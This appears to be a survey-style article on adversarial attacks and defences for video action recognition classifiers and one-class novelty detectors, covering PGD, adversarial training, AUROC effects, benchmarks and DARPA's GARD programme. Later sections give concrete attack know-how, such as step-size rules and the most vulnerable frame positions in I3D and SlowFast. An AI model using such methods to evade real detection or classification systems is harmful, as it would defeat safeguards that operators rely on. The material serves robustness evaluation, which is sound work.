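# Adversarial robustness of action recognition and novelty detection

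## The two tasks and what an adversarial attack does to each

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to answer correctly when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, which identify the object in a photograph. Two other computer vision tasks are also vulnerable to such attacks but have received far less attention. In action recognition, a model identifies what a person is doing in a video, such as riding a bike or shaking hands. In one-class novelty detection, a model trained on examples of a single class determines whether a new input belongs to that class. A factory could use such a detector to find defective parts.

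Attackers can use much the same calculation against either kind of model, but they want a different error from each, and the way to measure the damage also differs.

### How a video classifier works

A video classifier assigns one action label to a video. Its input is a clip, a fixed number of frames sampled from the video, usually 16 or 32 (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition*). The network computes a score for each action, and the action with the highest score becomes the label.

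Designs differ mainly in how they handle motion. A two-stream network combines two networks, one that takes ordinary colour frames and one that takes optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each point appears to move between frames. The classifier averages the scores from the two. Optical flow takes a lot of computation, and storing it for one large dataset, Kinetics-400, takes 4.5 terabytes.

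3D convolutional networks slide small filters across the height and width of each frame, as an ordinary image network does, and also along the time axis. A filter can therefore respond to a moving edge without optical flow. These networks were hard to train until 2017, when I3D started its 3D filters from the weights of a network already trained on photographs. Transformers, the newest of the three designs, cut the clip into small patches and use attention, which computes how much each patch should use information from every other patch, in the same frame or a different one.

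One clip covers only part of a video, so testers usually average the network's scores over several clips. For 3D networks, Zhu and colleagues describe a standard scheme that takes 10 clips spread evenly over the video, takes three crops of 256 × 256 pixels from each, and averages the scores over all 30 views. This averaging affects attack results because fooling the network on one clip is easier than fooling the average of 30 views, at least if the attacker has altered only some of the frames used in those views.

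Motion also matters less than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues point out that in several popular datasets a single frame is often enough to identify the action. A network can classify a clip as "riding a bike" by detecting the bike, and a cricket pitch suggests bowling. On such classes, a video classifier may behave much like an image classifier, and an attack may succeed by corrupting appearance alone.

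### How a one-class novelty detector works

In novelty detection, an input is "normal" if it belongs to the class the detector was trained on and "anomalous" otherwise. The training set has no anomalous examples because they are often missing, badly sampled or hard to define in advance (Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*). For example, a factory has thousands of pictures of good parts but no complete list of possible defects.

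The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network in two halves. An encoder compresses the input $x$ into a short internal code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training on normal inputs makes the rebuilt version close to the original. The detector's novelty score, the number that should be high for anomalous inputs, is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \lVert \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) - x \rVert^2$$

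The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten 8s should rebuild a new 8 well and a 3 badly, perhaps as something closer to an 8. The mismatch between the 3 and its reconstruction raises the score.

Training lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error on normal inputs, but nothing in it raises the error on other inputs, so high error on novel inputs is only an assumption. Some autoencoders reconstruct kinds of inputs they have never trained on quite well, and an attacker can look for small changes that make this happen. Other detectors don't use reconstruction error as their score. Sabokrou and colleagues, for example, train a second network in competition with the autoencoder and use that network's output. The autoencoder with reconstruction error is still the simplest case, and it is the default detector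 in the experiments in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021).

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model's output wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term for image classifiers.

The change has to be deliberate, because random noise does far less harm. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero.

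To make "small" precise, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε. The most common rule limits each pixel value separately:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input, and the norm on the left is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 levels. Other rules limit the total size of the change or the number of altered pixels. For video, the per-pixel rule applies in every frame, and some attacks add other limits, such as how many frames they alter.

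Staying within the budget is a proxy for leaving the true answer unchanged. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, since someone trying to evade a detector has no reason to keep changes within 8/255. They still defend the limits because a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a model that passes may still be easy to fool by other means.

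Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes have such an effect by starting from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the output therefore grows with $n$, even though no single value moves by more than ε.

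A 16-frame colour clip at 256 × 256 has about 3.1 million values, roughly a thousand times as many as a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072. Under the formula, this would make the clip a thousand times easier to attack only if the average weight stayed the same size as the input grew. Real networks are also not linear, so only experiments on video classifiers can show how the larger input affects robustness.

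### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right)$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse; $\theta$ is the model's weights; and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each input value would raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign of each entry and moves the value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ then brings any value that has changed by more than the budget $\varepsilon$ back to that limit.

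Take one pixel with an original value of 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. The allowed range is 92 to 108. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, say 103. If the gradient is positive each time, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Every other pixel moves in the same update. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

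The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. It needs much less computation than an attack that takes repeated steps, but it is usually weaker.

The update applies to video as well as photographs. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, formulate it for a video of $T$ frames, using a perturbation that contains one set of changes per frame. To attack a novelty detector, the attacker replaces the classification loss with an objective based on the novelty score.

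PGD does not always find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were very close. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covers small image classifiers, so the conjecture is a reasonable starting guess for a video classifier or a detector. A poorly chosen step size can also make PGD look much weaker than it is.

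### Adversarial training

The same update is also the core of the best-known defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that most increases the current model's loss on each training example. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those altered examples. Old adversarial examples stop working as the weights change, so training has to generate new ones throughout. With ten-step PGD, that means ten extra gradient computations every time the model trains on an example, which is a lot of computation when the example is a video clip.

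If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no change within the budget fools the model on those examples. PGD only approximates the solution, so adversarial training gives evidence of robustness but not proof. A proof for a particular input is called a certificate and requires other methods.

Adversarial training is also difficult for novelty detection because the inner maximisation needs examples to attack, and a one-class training set contains only normal ones. Training can therefore cover changes that make normal inputs look novel, but not changes that make novel inputs look normal. Lo and colleagues train under this restriction.

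### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without them. A black-box attacker may query the model and observe its outputs, or may compute the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also fools the target (a transfer attack). Usage varies, and *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes query-based attacks as grey-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks.

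The choice between white-box and transfer attacks changes the measured accuracy a good deal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks in their tests and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Reporting only the higher figure would describe robustness to a weaker attacker. Carlini and colleagues insist on white-box evaluation because a model that truly resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

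Knowing all the weights is not enough if the attacker ignores the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and targets the defended system as a whole. For example, if a defence cleans each frame before classification, the attacker has to find changes that survive the cleaning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker builds the attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence.

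Many defences have looked good only because they were tested with poorly suited attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the inventors had used. The inventors had already tested nearly all of these defences with attacks meant to be adaptive. Being broken doesn't make a defence worthless, but a robustness figure is reliable only if the attack used to measure it suited the defence.

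### Wrong labels, false alarms and missed anomalies

An attacker tries to make a video classifier output the wrong label. In an untargeted attack on a classifier with 101 possible actions, any of the 100 wrong labels counts as success. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must output the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

A novelty detector classifies each input as normal or anomalous, so an attacker can cause two kinds of error. The attacker can raise a normal input's novelty score above the threshold, causing a false alarm, or lower an anomalous input's score below it, so that the detector misses the anomaly. Someone with something to hide would obviously want the detector to miss it, but false alarms can also do harm, since an operator who gets hundreds of them a day may well switch the detector off.

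Two common measures for classifiers are easily confused. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified clean inputs for which the attack causes the error the attacker intended. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 videos correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 45%, and the attack success rate is 50%.

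Researchers usually evaluate detectors with AUROC rather than accuracy, because accuracy depends on the threshold the operator chooses. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs that trigger false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

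Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and three anomalous inputs score 4, 5 and 6. The anomalous input scores higher in all nine pairs of an anomalous and a normal input, so AUROC is 1.0. If an attacker raises every normal score by 2 and lowers every anomalous score by 2, the normal inputs score 3, 4 and 5, and the anomalous ones score 2, 3 and 4. The anomalous input then scores higher in one pair and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC falls to 2/9, or about 0.22.

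So an attack can push AUROC far below chance, and even to 0 if every anomalous input scores below every normal one. The drop also depends on which inputs the attacker may perturb. If the normal scores in this example rise by 2 and the anomalous scores stay the same, AUROC falls only to 0.78.

### The datasets

Research on the two tasks repeatedly uses six datasets. The figures for the three action datasets come from Zhu and colleagues, except the UCF101 split, which comes from Kinfu and Vidal. The figures for the other three come from Lo and colleagues.

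| Dataset | Contents | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCF101 | YouTube videos of 101 actions | 13,320 videos, split into 9,537 for training and 3,783 for testing |
| HMDB51 | Short clips of 51 actions, mostly from films | 6,849 clips |
| Kinetics-400 | Ten-second videos of 400 actions | About 240,000 training and 20,000 validation videos |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour images in 10 classes | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
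| MVTec-AD | Images of 15 kinds of object and texture, some with defects | 3,629 training and 1,725 test images |
| ShanghaiTech | Video from 13 scenes, with anomalous events in the test part | 274,515 training and 40,791 test frames |

Kinetics-400 is distributed as a list of links, so two groups may test on somewhat different videos. CIFAR-10 is a classification dataset that researchers adapt for novelty detection. They treat one class as normal, train on it alone, add the other nine at test time, and average the AUROC over all ten choices of normal class. MVTec-AD and ShanghaiTech contain real anomalies, which makes them closer to practical use. But Lo and colleagues shrink every image and frame to 32 × 32 pixels, and at that size a fine defect may be barely visible even without an attack.

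## Why robustness research concentrated on image classification

### How large the imbalance is

The best-known list of papers on adversarial examples isn't sorted by task, so it doesn't directly show how few concern video or novelty detection. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, kept the list until September 2025, and it had 13,697 entries according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University has continued it using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which had identified another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. Many titles from August 2026 concern language models and vision-language models. The field may be moving from image classifiers to language models rather than to action recognition or novelty detection.

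*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) examines the related question of how vision models cope with noise, blur, bad weather and other changes not designed to fool them. Of the 53 studies it reviewed, 38 dealt with image classification, four with object detection and two with segmentation, which labels every pixel. The review left out purely adversarial work and concentrated on images, so it can't show video's share, but it shows that classification dominated even among image tasks.

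The remaining evidence comes from researchers' descriptions of their own field. In February 2019, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a call for proposals from the US defence research agency DARPA, stated that adversarial research had so far dealt mainly with still images and with classifiers. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues found only "limited work" on attacking video models. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, covers more than 400 papers published at six leading venues over three years, and notes that even papers at the general machine-learning venues mostly ran their tests on visual models.

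In novelty detection, Lo and colleagues (2021) knew of only one earlier defence designed for anomaly detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites two papers on attacks against novelty detectors and calls for more. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) still described research on defending action recognition as scarce and compared its method with only two others.

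The imbalance is almost certainly real, because these reports agree across five years and both tasks, although nobody has measured it reliably. Researchers who publish on a topic have a reason to call it neglected, and DARPA was justifying a new programme. Zhu and colleagues had less at stake because they were surveying action recognition in general.

### A head start for images

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, image classification already had strong neural networks to attack, but action recognition did not. According to Zhu and colleagues, hand-designed motion features dominated action recognition until 2015. DeepVideo, an early convolutional network for video, reached 65.4% accuracy on UCF101, compared with 87.9% for the best hand-designed features. Two-stream networks then matched those features at 88.0%. Kinetics-400, now the usual large dataset for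 action recognition, appeared only in 2017, the same year as the PGD paper by Mądry and colleagues.

Novelty detection also started late. Its earlier algorithms mainly used support vector machines, which fit a boundary around the training data, before deep autoencoders took over.

By then, anyone with a new defence for image classifiers could compare it with published results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Researchers who tested on video had few earlier results for comparison, and reviewers had little basis for judging theirs. This would have given researchers a reason to stay with images even when their methods were general. The explanation is plausible but unmeasured, and it accounts for the early lead of image research better than for the gap that remained in 2024.

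### What it costs to attack a video test set

In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty of testing video classifiers to the time dimension, which adds complexity and computation. How much computation it adds depends heavily on how the tester samples the videos.

PGD needs one gradient pass per step: the network computes its output, then works backwards to find how each input value affects the loss. If the classifier averages its scores over several views of a video, an attack on that average needs a gradient pass through every view at each step. With 20 steps, the totals are:

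| Test set | Inputs | Views per input | Gradient passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| UCF101 test split, one clip | 3,783 | 1 | 75,660 |
| Kinetics-400 validation set, one clip | 20,000 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Kinetics-400 validation set, ten clips | 20,000 | 10 | 4,000,000 |
| Kinetics-400 validation set, ten clips with three crops each | 20,000 | 30 | 12,000,000 |

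The full Kinetics-400 test therefore takes 60 times as many passes as CIFAR-10, and each pass requires more computation. Zhu and colleagues measured 33.3 billion operations for a 50-layer I3D network to process a 32-frame clip, compared with 4.1 billion for a network of the same depth to process a single frame. Multiplying the two ratios gives a nearly 500-fold difference in total computation. The real difference is probably larger, because a CIFAR-10 picture is much smaller than the 224 × 224 frame in that comparison.

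Zhu and colleagues measured running times of 0.0372 seconds per clip and 0.0088 seconds per frame on one Tesla V100 graphics processor. At those speeds, the forward passes alone would take about five days for Kinetics-400 and half an hour for the image test. These timings are for one input at a time, and processing inputs in batches would shorten both.

But researchers can avoid running the full test by using a smaller dataset or a sample of videos. Attacking one clip from each UCF101 test video takes fewer passes than attacking CIFAR-10. Each pass takes 33.3 billion operations rather than 4.1 billion, so the total computation is only about three times as much. Ramesh Babu and colleagues used UCF101 and HMDB51, which are both far smaller than Kinetics-400. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 Kinetics-400 videos in *VCR-Bench*, which they describe as the first open benchmark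 to test video classifiers, attacks and defences under one protocol. On a newer A100 processor, the average time per video ranged from 2.3 to 35.7 seconds, depending on the model. At those speeds, attacking all 20,000 validation videos would take between 13 hours and 8 days per model for each attack.

A sample of 100 is too small to reliably detect small differences between two defences. If the true robust accuracy is 50%, the measured figure will often be off by 5 percentage points and occasionally by 10. The sample can also include at most 100 of the 400 actions.

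The amount of computation video requires is thus a good reason for the shortage of large-scale results, especially on adversarial training, but not for the shortage of video results overall. Nor does it explain the neglect of novelty detection, where Lo and colleagues used inputs no larger than CIFAR-10 images.

### What counts as a failure

Robust accuracy is simple to measure for an image classifier because every test image has a fixed label. A novelty detector's performance can also be summarized in a single number, AUROC, but the tester must still decide which inputs the attacker may change.

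Earlier work had differed on which inputs to attack. Lo and colleagues point out that the method ARAE had been tested only against attacks on normal inputs, and APAE only against attacks on anomalous ones. They ran both kinds of attack on the same undefended detector, using MNIST. Attacking only the anomalous inputs lowered its AUROC from 0.964 to 0.939, while attacking only the normal ones lowered it to 0.167, so neither result could be inferred from the other.

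Defence is also harder because the training set contains no anomalies, so a method that works for a classifier needs at least some redesign before anyone can test it on a novelty detector. This is probably a major reason novelty detection attracted less work.

This explanation is weaker for action recognition, where every video has a label. But measured accuracy there depends on the number of frames, how far apart they are, how the tester crops them, and how many clips are averaged. Plinskiy and colleagues say these choices, along with incompatible software, make reported results hard to compare. The test data is also unstable. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 5% of the Kinetics videos disappear from the internet every year.

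### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Image classification also has shared tools for measuring robustness. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, which avoids a common cause of weak attacks. The third searches for the smallest change that moves the input across a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

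RobustBench, from the same year, is a public leaderboard of image classifiers with a library of downloadable models. Its standard test is AutoAttack, with a fixed perturbation limit for each dataset, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Anyone with a new image defence can run the same test and compare the result with dozens of others.

One part of AutoAttack can't work on a detector with a single novelty score. PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier is extremely confident, that probability rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and the attack stalls. AutoAttack gets around this with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

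$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the three highest scores are 9, 6 and 3, and the correct class scores 9. The loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the classifier far more confident, but the loss is still −0.5 and the attack still has a gradient to follow. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

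A novelty detector has no runner-up and no third-highest score. Treating "normal" and "anomalous" as two classes doesn't help. There is still no third score, and with the second-highest score in its place the ratio would always be exactly −1 or 1, so its gradient would be zero. (The targeted version of the loss, which AutoAttack uses by default, needs four classes.)

This mismatch is an obstacle to using AutoAttack unchanged, but detectors can still be tested well. PGD can use the novelty score as its loss, and Square Attack only needs a number to raise or lower. Video classifiers don't have the mismatch because they output 51, 101 or 400 class scores. Video lacked an agreed test and a leaderboard. Video language models, which answer questions about a video in text, were a partial exception. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) includes an adversarial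 classification task, on which most models did worse than on clean videos.

The shared tools probably helped preserve the imbalance by making another paper on image classification easier to evaluate than a first paper on a different task. They can't have caused the original imbalance, because DARPA was already describing it in 2019.

### DARPA's attempt to broaden the field

DARPA designed GARD to move research beyond still images. It planned the programme to run for 48 months in three phases, with an assumed start in December 2019. The shared testbed had to support still images, audio and video. Teams building defences had to work on still images and also on audio, video or both, so a team could meet the requirements without working on video.

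DARPA also set numerical targets. One of them compares how much accuracy a new defence recovers under attack with how much an existing defence recovers:

$$\frac{M - P}{B - P}$$

$P$ is the accuracy under attack without any defence, $B$ the accuracy with the existing defence, and $M$ the accuracy with the new one. By the last phase, DARPA wanted this ratio to exceed 3 for images and 100 for video. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio above 100 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than one percentage point. DARPA evidently expected existing defences to recover almost no accuracy on video.

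The testbed, Armory, includes an action recognition scenario on UCF101. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, the supplied model is a 3D convolutional network that takes colour frames and imitates the features of an optical-flow network. It classified 92% of 100 clean videos correctly. An attack that altered only a border around each frame, with its size set to 10% in the test configuration, reduced accuracy to zero. A flickering attack reduced it to between 37% and 51%, depending on how visible the flicker was.

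The baseline defence was video compression, which can remove small changes to pixel values. It restored accuracy to 81% against the weakest version of an attack that selects the most influential frames, but only to 3% against the 10% border. When the baseline recovers 81 points, even a perfect defence cannot raise the ratio above about 1.2. Interpreting DARPA's targets therefore required knowing which attack and which existing defence were used to calculate them.

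According to DARPA's *GARD* page, researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research developed the programme's shared resources, and outside researchers can get Armory through GitHub. It's unclear whether anyone still maintains Armory. An update to the UCF101 scenario is dated July 2021, and GARD was scheduled to finish in late 2023.

DARPA's GARD programme also funded work on novelty detection, although DARPA's list of example tasks included only object detection, localisation, classification and prediction. Lo and colleagues acknowledge a GARD grant for their work on PrincipaLS, a defence designed specifically for novelty detectors.

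### Whether methods for images carry over

The concentration on images would matter much less if image methods worked elsewhere with small changes. PGD is one that does. Mumcu and Yilmaz adapted it to video simply by computing the gradient for the whole clip and changing every frame. On four video classifiers, the adapted attack produced wrong labels with an average probability between 0.92 and 0.99, compared with 0.06 to 0.39 for a flickering attack designed for video. These figures measure confidence in a wrong label, not attack success rate, and each attack used its inventors' settings rather than a common budget. Even so, an attacker who has the model's weights seems to need little that is specific to video.

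The case is weaker for defences. Lo and colleagues found that defences from classification did not transfer well to novelty detectors, and that PrincipaLS did not transfer well to a classifier. The two earlier video defences in Mumcu and Yilmaz's comparison have no counterpart for a single photograph. One uses optical flow to build substitute frames and compares the model's outputs on them with its outputs on the originals, and the other shuffles the frames. An attack adapted from images without accounting for those steps would test these defences poorly.

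A direct test of whether findings on images carry over to other tasks would take defences whose ranking on image classifiers is already known, adapt each to a video classifier and a novelty detector, and run an adaptive attack on every version. This would show whether the ranking holds and whether the gains are of similar size. The test should also include defences designed for each task, trained with the same amount of computation. If these specialised defences did no better, it would be reasonable to keep developing methods on images, where experiments take little computation, and check them on other tasks later. If the ranking changed, or if attacks that exploit the order of frames broke defences that had withstood ordinary PGD, a good result on CIFAR-10 would be weak evidence that a defence works on a video classifier.

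## Attacking a video classifier with access to its weights

An attacker who has a video classifier's weights can run PGD on a whole clip much as they would on a photograph. The attacker must choose the maximum total change to each value, the step size, and which parts of the clip may change.

### The budget

A limit of 8/255 per value sounds the same for a small picture and a video, but it allows a much larger total change to the video. One measure of total change is the L2 length: square the change to every value, add up the squares and take the square root. If all $n$ values move by the full ε, the length reaches the maximum that the limit allows:

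$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, this gives:

| Input | Values ($n$) | $\sqrt{n}$ | Largest L2 length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| One 112 × 112 colour frame | 37,632 | 194.0 | 6.1 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388.0 | 12.2 |
| Clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 776.0 | 24.3 |

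The clip has 196 times as many values as the 32 × 32 image, so a limit of 8/255 per value allows a perturbation whose L2 norm is 14 times as large on UCF101 as on CIFAR-10. This makes the clip easier to attack only if the distance to the nearest wrong label is less than 14 times as large for the clip as for the image.

The formula also helps compare attacks that change only part of a clip. Changing one frame out of 32 uses $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 18%, of the length available when every frame changes. In a 16-frame clip, an attacker changing only one frame would need to move each of its values by 32/255 instead of 8/255 to reach the full 24.3.

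### The step size

Kinfu and Vidal measured how much the step size matters on UCF101. They attacked a 3D convolutional network with many combinations of step size α and number of steps, and recorded the loss each combination reached. Only a narrow range of step sizes came close to the maximum. The best α was about 1 for a budget of 4 and about 1.8 for a budget of 8, both in levels on the 0–255 scale. Across budgets from 1 to 12, a straight line fitted the best values well:

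$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 0.2\,(\varepsilon + 1)$$

If the step size α is too small, the attack cannot use its full budget ε. With a budget of 8 levels, ten steps of 0.2 can move a value by at most 2. A step that is too large prevents fine adjustment. Once α reaches 2ε, or 16 levels here, one step takes a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and the projection removes any excess. Every value can then only jump between +8 and −8. A step of 16 therefore gives the same attack as a step of 100, which explains why Kinfu and Vidal found the loss to be flat above 2ε.

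Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains after whichever attack the tester ran, so a badly chosen step makes a model look robust. Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network fell from 92.3% accuracy to about 2% under attack. If another tester reported 40% for the same network at the same budgets, the extra 38 points would come from a weaker attack.

The units are easy to get wrong. Many programs store pixel values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8 levels becomes 0.0314. Putting 0.0314 into the rule gives a step of 0.206, which is 53 levels and more than six times the budget. The correct step on the 0-to-1 scale is 1.8/255, or about 0.007.

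The rule comes from one network and one dataset, so testers should treat it as a starting point and try several values around it. Adversarial training doesn't seem to upset it much. After ten epochs of training with a budget of 8, the same step was still the best for Kinfu and Vidal's network, and the range of good steps had widened. (They went on to design training defences from these findings.)

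Another common choice is to divide the budget by the number of steps. With a budget of 8 and 30 steps, each step is 0.27 levels, far below the 1.8 that the rule gives. A value can then reach its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at all 30 steps. Success rates measured this way may well be underestimates.

### Changing the whole clip or only part of it

The simplest attack changes every value in every frame, and current classifiers have almost no resistance to it. In 2026, Plinskiy and colleagues ran a 20-step attack at 8/255, and their undefended models averaged 5.2% robust accuracy.

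An attacker who can change the whole video thus has little need for a cleverer method. Still, altering fewer frames takes less computation and may be harder to notice, and an attacker who uploads a forbidden video to a sharing site wants it to stay watchable.

Most of the attacks designed around such limits date from 2018 to 2021 and were tested on the networks of that time. The 14 attacks in Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark include no one-frame, flickering, border or optical-flow attack. The older success rates therefore don't show how well these attacks work on today's transformers, although it would be surprising if networks that fail so badly under the full attack resisted all the restricted ones.

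### A few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, described their attack as the first on video. It searches for a change $E$ to the clip $X$ that solves

$$\min_{E}\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert E_t \rVert_2 \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - p_y(X+E)\bigr)$$

Here $E_t$ is the change to frame $t$, $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct label, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls as the correct label becomes less likely. The sum in the first term is the L2,1 norm, which adds the L2 lengths of the changes to each frame.

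This norm favours changes concentrated in a few frames. If a change with an L2 length of 5 is all in one frame, the sum is 5. If it's spread evenly over four frames, each frame's share has a length of 2.5 and the sum is 10. An ordinary L2 penalty would be 5 in both cases, so it would give the attacker no reason to leave any frame unchanged.

Wei and colleagues attacked classifiers that first run an image network on each frame and then pass the results to a recurrent network, which reads them in order and carries a memory forward. They expected a disturbance early in the video to stay in this memory and affect later frames. To control how many frames changed, they also added a mask that blocked changes to all but the first few. On 40-frame UCF101 videos, they reported these fooling rates (the share of attacked videos that the network misclassified):

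| Frames changed | Fooling rate | Average size of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The last column matters because this attack has no fixed budget. The λ term discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them, and the measured change grew nearly 28-fold as the number of frames fell from 40 to 1. Wei and colleagues still judged the altered frames to look the same as the originals. Each iteration was also much faster with fewer frames, taking 2.85 seconds for all 40 and 0.09 seconds for one.

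The evidence that memory spreads the disturbance is moderately good. By changing the first 20 frames, Wei and colleagues fooled two recurrent networks with long memories on 100% of videos, a simpler recurrent network on 95.2%, and a network that averages its frame features on 87.3%. Memory seems to help the attacker, but the averaging network has no memory and can still fail when half its frames are altered. In one of their examples, the effect faded with time, and the last four frames regained their correct labels.

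Researchers still use sparse attacks as tests. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a way to detect adversarial inputs, includes an experiment with a sparse attack on 65 UCF101 videos from two classes.

### One frame

Most later classifiers replaced recurrent memory with convolutions over time. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, attacked three of these networks on Kinetics-400 by changing a single frame of a 32-frame clip. The attack is PGD without a random start, applied to that frame alone, with 30 steps of ε/30 each. Before attacking, they looked for the most vulnerable frame position in each network, which they could find even with random noise on about 100 clips. The table gives the fooling rates on 4,000 videos, with ε in levels out of 255:

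| Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

When they ran the attack of Wei and colleagues on the same networks, it reached 81%, 72% and 68%. That attack was designed for recurrent networks and has no fixed budget, so the results aren't fully comparable.

The vulnerable positions follow from how each network samples its frames. In I3D they are frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. The first layer of I3D processes windows of five frames, moving forward two frames each time, and the next layer keeps only every second result. The remaining windows end at those frames. Within a window, the average sizes of the weights are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame gets about 59% of the total weight.

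SlowFast runs two networks side by side, one on all 32 frames and the other on every fourth frame. The eight frames that both networks receive are the vulnerable ones.

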